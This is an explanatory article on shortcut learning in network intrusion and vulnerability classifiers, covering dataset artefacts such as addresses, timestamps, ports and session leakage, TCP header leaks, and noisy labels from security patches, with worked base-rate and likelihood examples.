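# Auditing deployed security classifiers for shortcut learning while attackers and software change

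## Security classifiers, shortcuts and changing data

A security classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort items into harmless and harmful. Organisations use these classifiers to find intrusions in network traffic and to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, in source code. Many score almost perfectly in tests but do much worse in use. A common cause is accidental features of the training data, such as the address of the machine that sent the attacks, which predict the label but have nothing to do with what an attack is. Auditors check whether a classifier depends on such features, and they have to keep checking because software and attackers keep changing.

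A network classifier usually reads flows, which are summary records of individual network conversations, with their addresses, ports, sizes and timings. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) started with 98 attributes per flow and set aside 17 that were administrative or revealed the answer. Of the remaining 81, 55 described behaviour (volumes, durations, gaps between packets) and 26 described circumstances, including device addresses, port numbers and absolute timestamps. Other classifiers go packet by packet. Kitsune, an intrusion detector re-examined in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), computes 115 features for every packet and passes them to a group of small neural networks that together measure how unusual the packet is. *ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) points out that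 encryption increasingly hides what packets contain, so modern traffic classifiers have to work from headers and from packet timing and size. The classifier outputs a label or a score, and a score above some threshold raises an alert. A security analyst then decides whether to dismiss the alert, investigate further or cut a machine off from the network.

A vulnerability classifier takes a function or a shorter piece of source code and labels it as vulnerable or not. VulDeePecker, another system in the study by Arp and colleagues, replaces variable names with generic ones, cuts each snippet to 50 tokens (words, numbers or symbols in the code) and feeds the sequence to a neural network. A developer or code reviewer then reads the flagged lines and decides whether they need repair.

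### Rare attacks and false alarms

How useful alerts are to the people who review them depends heavily on how rare real attacks are. Suppose that 1,000,000 flows cross a network in a day and 100 of them belong to attacks. The classifier has a recall of 99%, the share of attack flows it flags, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of harmless flows it flags. It therefore flags 99 attack flows and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged flows that belong to attacks, is 99 out of roughly 1,100, or 9%. At five minutes per alert, reviewing the day's alerts would take about 92 hours. Raising precision to 50% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

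This affects the usual summary scores very differently, so a reader who sees only one score can get aNarrow or misleading impression of the classifier. Accuracy in the example is 99.9%, but a program that never flagged anything would score higher. F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 0.17. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the attack and harmless classes, is 0.58 because the harmless class's score is nearly perfect.

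*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, gave false alarms as one of several reasons why machine learning had had so little success in operational intrusion detection. They argued that a shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, whereas each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and each missed intrusion may do much more harm. They also pointed to the variety of harmless traffic, the shortage of realistic test data, and what they called the semantic gap, meaning that a detector reports that something is statistically odd but the operator needs to know what it means. *BARS* (2026) still treats false alarms as the main constraint on adoption, and lists analyst fatigue and suppressed alerts among their consequences.

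### Shortcuts and core features

A problem similar to the semantic gap arises inside the classifier. A high score shows that some pattern in the data separates attacks from harmless traffic, but not which pattern. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its current name and used it to group scattered failures from image recognition, language processing and medicine. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

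For an audit, it helps to define shortcuts in terms of features rather than rules. Let Y be the label, and let an environment be a setting in which somebody collects data, such as a network, a period, a software project or a dataset. A feature Z is a core feature if P(Y | Z), the probability of the label given Z, is the same in every environment. A feature S is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but P(Y | S) changes between environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) applies nearly the same condition as the one for core features to a set of features together, requiring the expected label given their values to be the same in every environment where those values occur.

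The formula also needs a condition about meaning, because an accidental correlation may hold in every environment available to an auditor. Unlike a shortcut, a core feature is part of what makes the traffic malicious or the code vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, combine both ideas when they screen encrypted traffic. They suspect a field if it predicts the label strongly, has no protocol-level connection with it, and behaves unstably across datasets. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that shortcut learning still lacks a unified formal definition. Some of the difficulty is probably permanent, because what counts as an accident depends on the classifier's task. An address range is the right signal if a company wants to block one network known for abuse, but it is a shortcut if the company wants to recognise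 intrusions from anywhere.

Base rates also complicate the definition. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is bad given Z are the odds before looking at Z multiplied by the likelihood ratio P(Z | bad) / P(Z | harmless). When attacks become rarer, P(Y | Z) falls for every feature, including core features. An auditor comparing two networks with different shares of attacks should compare likelihood ratios or first reweight the data to a common base rate, because otherwise every feature will look like a shortcut.

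A classifier with two yes-or-no features illustrates why training favours shortcuts. Z records whether a machine has tried many ports in a short time, as machines do when scanning a network for open services. S records whether the packets carry the time-to-live value typical of the laboratory computer that sent the attacks. Time-to-live is a counter that starts at a default set by the sending operating system, commonly 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows, and drops by one at each hop. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes how a model can use this counter to memorise which machine produced a flow without learning anything about attacks.

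Suppose half of the training flows are attacks, S agrees with the label 95% of the time and Z 85%, and the two err independently. Out of 10,000 flows, both features are right on 8,075 and both are wrong on 75. They conflict on the remaining 1,850, and S is right on 1,425 of these. A learner that minimises its errors will therefore follow S whenever the two conflict, so its predictions will always match S, and Z will affect only its confidence. This classifier is 95% accurate, against 85% for one built on Z alone, so anyone comparing the two would choose the first.

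If both classifiers are installed on a network where the counter is unrelated to attacks, S agrees with the label only half the time. The accuracy of the classifier that relied on S falls from 95% to 50%, while the one built on Z still scores 85%. The failed classifier's stated confidence is also misleading. Where S and Z conflict, the training data justified 77% confidence in S, but S is now right in only 15% of such flows. An attacker could reduce this classifier's recall to zero by setting the counter to a harmless-looking value on every attack flow.

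The case is a variant of a well-known experiment. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green so that colour predicted the class better than shape did, and ordinary training learned to use the colour. Kamath and colleagues reduced this to two bits. In their version, the core bit agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere, while the shortcut bit agrees 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Ordinary training on the pooled data learns to follow the shortcut. When the correlation flips, so that the shortcut bit agrees only 10% of the time, the learned rule is wrong on 90% of cases, and its squared error is nearly twice that of a rule that always predicts zero. The shortcut's reliability differed between the two training environments while the core bit's did not, which was evidence that the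 shortcut was unreliable, but pooling the data discarded that difference.

In all these examples, the core feature only partly predicts the label. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that the most common hypothesis for why models rely on shortcuts is that they use other features to compensate for this. This may not be the whole explanation, because the same paper describes models that rely on a simple but less predictive feature even when a complicated, fully predictive one is available. In that case, better core features would reduce reliance on shortcuts but not eliminate it.

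### Why an ordinary test set misses them

Developers normally test a classifier by shuffling one dataset and splitting it at random into training and test sets. This cannot expose a shortcut because, as Zhao and colleagues note, training and test data from the same dataset share the same spurious correlations. In the worked case, the rule that follows S would again score 95% on a held-out test set, and the rule that follows Z would score 85%. A larger test set would only make those figures more precise.

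Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these pictures correctly using at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels or position, and testing it on more pictures of the same kind could not show which it had learned. When the positions were changed, the network's accuracy dropped to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned position. An auditor therefore needs a verification set, meaning labelled data from an environment other than the training one.

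Security research was slow to take this up. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers, published over ten years at four leading security conferences, for ten common methodological errors. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the errors. Spurious correlations, their term for what shortcuts exploit, were fully present in 20% of the papers. Sampling bias, where the collected data do not represent the real problem, was fully present in 60%. The 20% figure is probably an undercount, because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and found it hard to judge papers that did not try to explain the model's decisions.

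The same researchers also showed how a classifier can learn a shortcut. They combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and trained the same kinds of malware classifier on each mixture. With one standard feature set, recall fell from 96.4% on the first mixture to 84.6% on the second, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, and to a large extent the classifier had learned which market an app came from. Traffic datasets contain comparable artefacts in their addresses and recording times, and code datasets contain them in details such as function names.

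### When the data change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it now receives. The term covers several kinds of events, which call for different responses.

In covariate shift, the frequencies of the features change but their relation to the label stays the same. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), a paper on malware detection, gives the example of harmless apps that change their behaviour because the platform has updated its programming interfaces. In label shift, the proportion of malicious items changes. If a new campaign raises the attacks in the earlier example from 100 to 1,000 per million flows, and the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, its precision rises from 9% to about 50%.

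Concept drift, in its strict sense, is a change in the relation between features and labels. Suppose that calling a library function without first checking the length of the input is a flaw, and that a new release of the library performs the check itself. The same line of code was vulnerable before the release but is not vulnerable after it. Security papers often use "concept drift" for all of these shifts. Alam and colleagues do so because, they argue, the separate effects are hard to disentangle in a finite sample. That is a fair reason, but the looser usage obscures whether the relation between features and labels has changed, which is the distinction that matters most for repair.

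Adversarial shift is defined by its cause and can take any of the forms above. It occurs when people change their behaviour to evade the classifier, for instance by disguising a malicious program's code or spreading a port scan over several days. Attackers tend to change shortcuts first, because they usually lose nothing by giving them up. They can alter core features too, but this takes more effort. Adversarial shift also affects the classes unevenly. On two Android datasets, Alam and colleagues found that classifiers were consistently less confident about malware than about harmless apps, and interpreted this as a sign that drift mainly affects the malicious class.

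Shortcuts do not explain every decline in accuracy. In the worked case, accuracy fell from 95% to 50%. A classifier trained on the same data without S would still have scored 85%, so 35 of the 45 lost points were avoidable. The other ten came from S and had never reflected detection ability. Suppose scanning habits had also changed, so that Z now agreed with the label only 60% of the time. The best possible classifier built from Z would have dropped to 60%, so most of the damage would have come from a shift that hurts any model using those features. Removing S would then recover ten points, and recovering the rest would require new features or new labels. Both events are concept drift in the strict sense, because both change the relation between the full set of features and the label. An operator therefore cannot tell from a concept drift alarm alone which of them has happened.

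### Audits and monitoring

An audit is a planned investigation of what a classifier relies on and how it fails. Monitoring is continuous measurement of a classifier's data and errors. It can show that these have changed and roughly when, but finding out whether the classifier relied on a shortcut requires an audit.

An audit before release is worth doing because a verification set will catch some shortcuts that a random split cannot, but it covers only the environments that somebody has sampled. Kamath and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, a small range of training environments is generally not enough to identify the predictors that stay valid across a broad class of environments. If two test networks both use fixed addresses, a classifier that relies on addresses can pass on both and fail on the first network that reassigns them daily. The classifier is deployed in a new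 environment, which changes again with every software update and every change in attackers' tactics.

Errors are also hard to notice once a classifier is in use. Alam and colleagues describe queues for automated malware analysis and a shortage of human analysts, both of which delay the labels that would show a classifier to be wrong. The delay is worst for missed intrusions, which are the errors that matter most. An analyst sees a false alarm and can mark it as false, but a missed intrusion raises no alert, so nobody examines it unless it comes to light in some other way. As a result, a classifier whose recall has collapsed can look much like one on a network with few attacks.

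## How network data teaches intrusion detectors shortcuts

Missed intrusions are hard to notice once a detector is in use, so operators rely heavily on how it performed before release, and that performance depends on the data. Organisations seldom publish their own traffic because it contains private information and nobody can say with certainty which connections were attacks. Researchers therefore often generate traffic in a testbed, a network of real or virtual machines on which they stage both attacks and ordinary use. They know when each attack happened and where it came from, which largely solves the labelling problem. But they also chose the attacking machine, the hour, the target and the tool, and a classifier can learn to recognise any of these choices instead of the attack.

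### From testbed to flow table

CICIDS2017, a widely used dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is a good example because Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen traced it from the raw packets to the finished table in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*. The institute built a victim network and a separate attacker network. Software agents imitated people browsing, sending email and transferring files, while the institute ran attack tools in scheduled time windows and recorded the packets. A program called CICFlowMeter then grouped packets with the same two addresses, the same two ports and the same transport protocol into flows. It closed a flow when the connection ended or after a 120-second timeout, and calculated about 80 statistics for each one. Finally, the institute labeled a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker's address and a victim's address during the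 window for that attack.

The published table included the addresses and times as columns. A classifier given these columns can learn the labelling rule and score very well without using any information about what the machines did.

D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, tested how well a single metadata column can identify attacks. Using ten intrusion datasets, they trained a small random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, on one column at a time. The source address alone often gave perfect results, because each machine in these testbeds is either an attacker or a victim and never changes role. The recording time alone gave about 70% accuracy on one dataset and 85% or more on the others. Even the source port, an arbitrary number picked by the sender's operating system, gave between 60% and over 90%. Linux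 and Windows pick from different ranges, so the port can reveal which system the attacker used.

Information from the addresses can remain in a dataset after the address columns are deleted. Some researchers computed features from the addresses, such as statistics over all flows from one machine, before dropping them. D'hooge and colleagues point out that these features contain the same shortcut, because attackers' flows and users' flows never fall into the same group.

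Other researchers leave the time in. CADE's developers did so when they tested the system, which detects inputs unlike its training data, on three attack types from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CICIDS2017. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) repeated the test without the timestamp. F1 fell from 0.9999 to 0.05 for infiltration, from 0.87 to 0.12 for password guessing over SSH (a protocol for remote login), and from 0.9997 to 0.76 for a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server until it stops responding. When they used a version of the dataset with corrected labels and flows, infiltration and denial of service stayed above 0.99 without the timestamp, and only password guessing fell, from 0.50 to zero. The timestamp therefore explains much of the original result, but for infiltration and denial of service, CADE's performance depended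 on it only when the data were faulty.

### Fixed target services

Most researchers know to remove addresses, but they more often keep the destination port because it identifies the service under attack. D'hooge and colleagues focused mainly on this feature. They balanced each dataset so that half the flows were attacks and guessing would score 50%. In the large majority of their tests, destination port alone separated attacks from harmless traffic with 70–100% accuracy. On whole datasets it reached 70.6% for CTU-13 (a collection of botnet recordings), 91.8% for CICIDS2017 and 96.3% for CIDDS-002, which contains only port scans. Training on 20% of the data instead of 80% made little difference.

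The reason is how the testbeds generate harmless traffic. Simulated users visit a few services, mostly websites, whereas a port scan probes many ports, so traffic to an unusual port is almost always an attack. The exceptions are subsets in which attackers and users used the same common ports. Accuracy was 58% and 68% in two denial-of-service subsets of ISCX-IDS2012, where attackers targeted the same web ports that the simulated users visited. It was 55% and 64% in two infiltration subsets of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where attackers and users shared the five most common ports in similar proportions.

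Accuracy on balanced data also makes the port look more useful than it is. The port-only forest was right on 84.6% of the harmless CICIDS2017 flows left over after balancing, a false-positive rate of 15.4%. On the network from the first section, with 100 attacks in a million flows a day, it would raise about 154,000 false alarms a day while catching 99 attacks. That is too many false alarms for practical use, but adding the port to a larger classifier would still raise its benchmark score, and a reader of the paper couldn't tell how much of the score came from the port.

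D'hooge and colleagues conclude that dataset publishers should leave out the port column. It carries no information if publishers balance harmful and harmless traffic on every port, and it becomes a shortcut if they don't. A test set with different attacks from the training set can at least reduce how much the shortcut inflates accuracy. On NSL-KDD, an older dataset that records the service instead of the port, the service column alone gave 90% accuracy after a random split but 75% on the official test set, which includes attacks on other services.

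### Broken flows and uniform attacks

Some shortcuts come from errors in processing the traffic. A TCP connection ends only when both sides have sent a closing packet. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first closing packet, so the connection's last packets became a separate flow, usually two packets long, with the same label as the original. Engelen and colleagues found that these extra flows made up 25.9% of CICIDS2017. A random forest learned to assign them to the right attack from details that depended on the attack tool, such as header length.

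The botnet traffic in the same dataset had a different problem. Infected machines tried to contact their controller, which refused about two in three attempts with a reset packet. The forest learned to treat reset packets as a sign of botnet traffic, so it was detecting failed connections. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows and moved attack connections that carried no data out of the attack classes, and F1 for botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. Overall accuracy was 0.99 before and after, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem. The repair may also have created a new shortcut, because the absence of reset packets became an important sign of botnet traffic, and the filter partly caused that absence.

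Flood and colleagues looked for such problems across seven datasets and more than 65 attack classes. They grouped similar flows and examined the raw packets of one example from each group. They found six recurring faults: attacks with too little variety, single features that reveal the class, unclear definitions of what counts as an attack, wrong labels, failed attacks that left nearly identical flows, and artificial variety caused by network trouble. Machines had to resend more than 34% of TCP packets in Bot-IoT and more than 15% in CICIDS2017, compared with a usual maximum of about 3%. The resulting irregularities can keep a classifier slightly below a perfect score, which hides how easy the rest of the task is.

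Flood and colleagues trained a random forest on each feature separately and recorded the best F1 to find features that reveal the class. For ten of the 14 attack classes in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, at least one feature alone gave an F1 of 0.99 or higher. The initial window size, which is the amount of data a machine says it can accept when a connection opens, predicted attacks with the denial-of-service tool Hulk almost perfectly. CICIDS2017 also contains Hulk attacks, but there the forest built on this feature identified none of them. The feature's predictive power in the later dataset therefore did not come from something that Hulk attacks have in common.

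Such shortcuts can also occur in features that seem to describe behaviour. Every denial-of-service attack in CICIDS2017 requested the same default web page, so in 97% of the attack flows the server returned about 11,595 bytes, an amount that no harmless flow matched. Flood and colleagues gave a random forest only two size measurements and the flow's duration. It was 99.7% accurate, as good as LUCID, a neural network that uses 100 values per flow. A detector could therefore still learn to recognise this one page even if a developer removed every address, port and timestamp.

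UNSW-NB15 has a similar weakness in its time-to-live values, which can reveal a sender's operating system. These values and the protocol together separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues changed the values, and the related protocol features, to match harmless traffic, and the altered attacks evaded every classifier they tried. This shows that an attacker would need to know very little about the classifier, but they edited the flow table, not live packets, so it does not prove that a real attack would still work after the change.

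Researchers rarely check for these flaws. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used these datasets and found that only a few of the research teams had examined the raw packets, and none seemed aware that some of the recorded attacks had failed. Newer datasets probably go unchecked too, since *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) reports that many recently published ones remain largely unanalysed.

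### The CyberFlowIoT-GICAP audit

Roy and Minu examined one such recent dataset, CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, which records attacks on household and industrial devices. About a fifth of its 3,617,388 flows belong to attacks, which fall into seven types. Recordings of only harmless traffic account for 849,395 flows, and the rest come from 126 capture sessions, most of which mix attacks with ordinary use.

In six of the recorded attack types, a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows. The exception was a man-in-the-middle (MITM) attack, in which the attacker secretly relays traffic between other devices, so the flows carry the victims' addresses. The dataset's creators also recorded the harmless traffic first and then each attack type in its own window on later days.

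Roy and Minu trained LightGBM (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the previous ones), a random forest, a neural network and a linear model on each of four feature sets. To prevent leakage, they put each capture session entirely in either the training set or the test set, and they repeated the split with three random seeds. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, with the standard deviation over the seeds.

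| Features | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75: behaviour, protocol fields, ports, device addresses | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 89.86 ± 6.42 |
| 69: the same without device addresses | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 89.33 ± 6.45 |
| 55: behaviour only | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |
| 61: behaviour and timestamps | 99.28 ± 0.42 | 97.37 ± 1.17 | 84.07 ± 13.03 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

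Adding timestamps to the behavioural features raised LightGBM's score from 92.58% to 99.28%. A decision tree can learn to label a flow an attack if it falls between two dates and has more than a certain number of packets, which rules out all the harmless traffic from other days. The linear model gained nothing from timestamps. It can only give time a single weight, so later flows become steadily more or less suspicious. The neural network did worse with timestamps, mainly because its recall on denial-of-service attacks averaged 72.5% with a standard deviation of 47.6 points. These figures suggest that one of its three runs failed badly.

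The timestamps helped even though no capture session appeared in both training and test data. Test sessions of the denial-of-service attacks were new recordings, but they came from the same time window as the training sessions, so the dates the classifier had learned still applied. Separating sessions does not expose this shortcut. No split of the dataset can show whether a classifier recognises the same attack in another month, because each attack type occurs in only one window. Roy and Minu detected the effect only because they trained with and without the timestamps.

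The rest of the table is less certain because scores vary by six to eight points depending on which sessions land in the test set. The rise from 88.36% to 92.58% is therefore weak evidence that ports and protocol fields cause overfitting, although the paper treats it as support for that claim. Even the 6.7-point gain from timestamps is smaller than one standard deviation of the behaviour-only score. Comparisons within each split would be more precise if every feature set used the same three splits, but the paper reports only means and standard deviations. The results for MITM attacks are much firmer. LightGBM's recall on them rose from 35.66% with behaviour alone to 99.50% with timestamps, and neither figure varied by more than half a point.

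One machine sent nearly all the attacks in six categories, yet removing the device addresses lowered LightGBM's macro-F1 by only 0.3 points. The other features were apparently enough for most attacks. The concentration shows that a shortcut was available, but auditors need a separate test to find out whether a classifier depends on it.

The 55 behavioural features were not enough to detect DNS beaconing, in which an infected device regularly contacts its controller through ordinary-looking lookups of internet names. LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network all had a recall of 27.78% with the full 75 features and zero with the behavioural ones. Roy and Minu attribute the drop to the loss of the attacker's address. But the smaller set also lacks ports and protocol fields, and the paper gives no beaconing result for the set that lacks only addresses, so the cause remains uncertain.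 The number of cases may also be very small, since recalls of one in four, one in four and one in three would produce exactly the reported mean and deviation. A single beacon looks much like any other lookup, and its regularity shows only across many flows, so a detector that reads one flow at a time had probably never learned to detect beaconing.

Roy and Minu then shuffled all the flows and split them at random, so flows from the same session ended up in both the training and test sets. LightGBM's attack recall rose by up to 14 percentage points, from 79.65% to 93.65% with the 69-feature set. Some other scores fell, so whether random splitting made the detector look better depended on the metric. With behavioural features, precision on attacks fell from 86.78% to 73.44%, and macro-F1 fell for three of the four feature sets.

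The paper goes too far in calling the patterns left in the behavioural features "genuine, invariant behavioral signatures" on the grounds that they gave recall above 99.8% on denial-of-service attacks, network scans and database attacks. Nearly all of these attacks came from one machine in one testbed, and the 11,595-byte web page shows that a size measurement can hide a shortcut. A verification set from another network would be a fairer test.

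### Packets of one session in training and test

Session leakage does far more damage when a classifier reads single packets. TCP numbers the bytes in each direction of a connection from a random starting value, and every packet carries a sequence number for its own direction and an acknowledgement number for the other. Packets from the same connection therefore have similar pairs of numbers, while packets from different connections almost never do. If the training data includes some labelled packets from a connection, a classifier can use these numbers to match the connection's other packets to them.

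Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, showed how much of the published success in encrypted traffic classification depends on letting packets from the same flow appear in both the training and test data. They tested a model of their own and five published pre-trained models, which first learn general patterns from unlabelled traffic and then train on labelled examples. The hardest of the six tasks was to identify which of 120 websites an encrypted packet belonged to. When they split the data packet by packet, as earlier work on packet classification had done, ET-BERT was 97.4% accurate. When they kept each flow entirely in either the training or the test set, its accuracy was 28.0%. The other four published models scored between 71% and 98% with the first split and between 37% and 44% with the second.

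Those two set-ups may have differed in other ways, such as how the researchers balanced the training data, so an experiment within the packet-by-packet split is more convincing evidence. Zhao and colleagues randomised only the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and TCP timestamps in the test packets, and ET-BERT's accuracy dropped from 97.4% to 19.5%. When they removed the same fields from the training data as well, accuracy recovered to 52.2%. That is still well above 28.0%, so other fields must have been leaking too. Pre-training contributed almost nothing, since a version of ET-BERT with random starting weights reached 97.1%.

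Keeping flows together solves only part of the problem. With that split, a simple random forest reached a macro-F1 of 78.0% on the website task, but only 39.4% without IP addresses. A site's servers have the same addresses in the training and test flows, so testing on this split cannot show whether the forest depends on them. Splitting by session had the same limitation with the timestamps in CyberFlowIoT-GICAP.

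Not every task became hard. On USTC-TFC2016, where the aim is to separate malware from ordinary applications, all the models stayed above 97% accuracy with flows kept together. This may be weak evidence of how well they detect encrypted malware traffic, because 94.7% of the sessions in that dataset were not encrypted (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*).

### Which header fields matter

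Like sequence numbers, the TCP timestamp and IP checksum can identify a session. The timestamp is a clock value that the sender adds to a packet, and its leading digits stay the same during a short connection. The checksum is calculated from the rest of the header, so neighbouring packets often have similar ones. Unlike the broken flows in CICIDS2017, both fields are normal parts of network traffic, so even a perfectly accurate recording would contain them.

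Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran 348 experiments, each time masking or randomising chosen fields and retraining one of two pre-trained models, ET-BERT or YaTC. Replacing addresses and ports with random values cut average accuracy from 0.96 to 0.51 for ET-BERT and from 0.90 to 0.62 for YaTC. When packets from one session could appear in both the training and test sets, also randomising sequence numbers, checksums and similar fields lowered accuracy by another five or six points. Randomising TCP timestamps and window sizes instead of those fields lowered it by four to six points.

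Wang and colleagues started from the data instead of a model. Across 19 public datasets of VPN, malware and application traffic, they ranked every header field X by how closely it was tied to the label Y. Their measure was adjusted mutual information:

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

Here I(X; Y) is how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, E[I] is the reduction that shuffled labels would produce by chance, and H is the uncertainty in each variable alone. The correction for chance matters because a field with many different values, such as a sequence number, can seem to predict any label in a limited sample. A score near zero means the field and label are no more related than chance would produce, and a score of one means that each determines the other.

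Addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three tasks. Wang and colleagues tested the less obvious fields by comparing the same applications on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. The distribution of TCP window sizes differed greatly between the two networks, with a divergence of 2.36, compared with 0.05 for IP packet length. A classifier that relies on window size could therefore fail just because a user's connection got worse.

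The ranking is a sensible way to list suspect fields, but it can miss some. Two fields can each be useless alone and still determine the label together, for example if an item is malicious exactly when the two differ. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' argument that a model can exploit a field only if that field is associated with the label on its own.

The paper tested models on only six of the 19 datasets, and most of the effects were small. Setting addresses and ports to zero lowered the accuracy of NetMamba, a pre-trained model, by 1.4 to 5.3 points on five datasets and by 10.3 points on the sixth, which covers ransomware. The text says that removing the server name, which many encrypted connections still send in readable form, caused noticeable drops everywhere. But in the paper's own figures, NetMamba did slightly better on three of the six datasets when the name was set to zero.

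These drops are much smaller than those Wickramasinghe and colleagues report, though the two studies used different models and inputs. But a small drop is weak evidence that a field is harmless, because the model may rely on another field instead. When Zhao and colleagues removed addresses from a random forest's inputs under the packet-by-packet split, accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 92.6%, and sequence and acknowledgement numbers became some of the model's most important features. An auditor who tested only addresses would have seen this small drop and missed the leak.

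### When a port or address is real evidence

Researchers disagree about whether intrusion detectors should use ports, addresses and timestamps. D'hooge and colleagues want ports and addresses removed from every model. Wang and colleagues argue that they can be useful in some settings, such as industrial networks whose layout rarely changes, and Zhao and colleagues regard keeping them as a design choice that produces a more specialised classifier. Flood and colleagues likewise allow timestamps when the data has real daily or weekly patterns.

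An example with port 22, the usual port for SSH, shows how both sides can be right. Suppose 10% of attack flows go to port 22 on any network. In a factory where machines almost never use SSH, one harmless flow in 100,000 goes there, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.00001, or 10,000. If one flow in 10,000 is an attack, a flow to port 22 has about a 50% chance of being one, which is well worth an analyst's time. In a software company where programmers use SSH all day, 5% of harmless flows go to port 22. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and at the same attack rate the chance is about 0.02%. A detector trained in the factory that flagged every flow to port 22 would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million flows at the software company.

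The port means the same thing in both places, but the harmless traffic around it differs. In a testbed, the researchers decide what that traffic looks like, so the port statistics reflect how they wrote the user simulation, and no deployed network will share them. The advice of D'hooge and colleagues therefore makes sense for public benchmarks. The factory's statistics come from the network that the detector will protect, so an auditor can ask the engineers there why SSH is rare and whether that is likely to last.

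Who can change the field also matters. An attacker guessing SSH passwords has to use whichever port the server listens on, but can easily switch to another source address. Malware operators can change the server names they contact, so Wang and colleagues consider the name a valid signal for recognising ordinary applications but a fragile one for malware. Defenders can change things too. If the factory's engineers start using SSH for remote maintenance, port 22 immediately stops being good evidence, and someone has to tell whoever maintains the detector.

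## How code datasets teach vulnerability detectors shortcuts

Researchers who write small programs with deliberate flaws know which code is vulnerable, much as those who stage a network attack know which flows belong to it. Early vulnerability detectors learned from collections of such programs. These programs are much simpler than real software, so most newer datasets take their labels from the repair history of open-source projects. These datasets label functions by whether developers changed them while fixing a flaw, but developers also change functions for other reasons.

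### Labels from security patches

Developers save each change to a project as a commit, which records the lines they removed and added, with a short message explaining why. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how BigVul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and similar datasets get their labels from commits. Their makers collect commits that fix known vulnerabilities, mostly from public vulnerability databases and bug trackers. They label the old version of each function changed by such a commit as vulnerable and the new version as safe. They also label functions that the commit didn't change as safe.

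This procedure assumes that a security fix changes only vulnerable functions. Suppose a developer fixes a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, by adding a parameter for the block's size to a function. Every function that calls it must now pass the size, so the commit changes them all and the dataset labels them all as vulnerable. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) checked 100 supposedly vulnerable functions from each of three popular datasets. Changes like these accounted for 38% to 66% of the wrong labels, and unrelated edits such as added comments for another 8% to 31%. Devign's creators had also picked commits by searching their messages for security-related words, which caused 54% of that dataset's wrong labels.

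Only 39% of the BigVul sample, 47% of the Devign sample and 65% of the DiverseVul sample contained the vulnerability. Ding and colleagues found a lower share for Devign, 24% of 50 functions, probably in part because they did not count flaws spread across several functions. At least a third of the "vulnerable" labels in every sample were wrong.

These errors are probably more common in long functions, so their effect differs from that of random errors, which would mostly lower the scores. Suppose a security commit has a 0.1% chance of touching any given line for reasons unrelated to the flaw. A 10-line function then has a 1% chance of receiving a wrong label, and a 200-line function has an 18% chance. Long functions also contain more real flaws because they have more code. A detector that learned only length would therefore do better than chance on both correct and incorrect labels, but it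 could not tell a developer what to repair.

### Copies, dates and PrimeVul

Code datasets also leak between training and test data, much as packets from one session do in network datasets. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul, and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes, had exact copies in the training data. Near-copies leak too. A developer who finds the same mistake in ten functions usually fixes them all in one commit, and a random split may put nine of those functions in the training set and one in the test set. A random split can also put a repaired function in the training set and its older, vulnerable version in the test set, so the detector trains on code newer than the code it is tested on.

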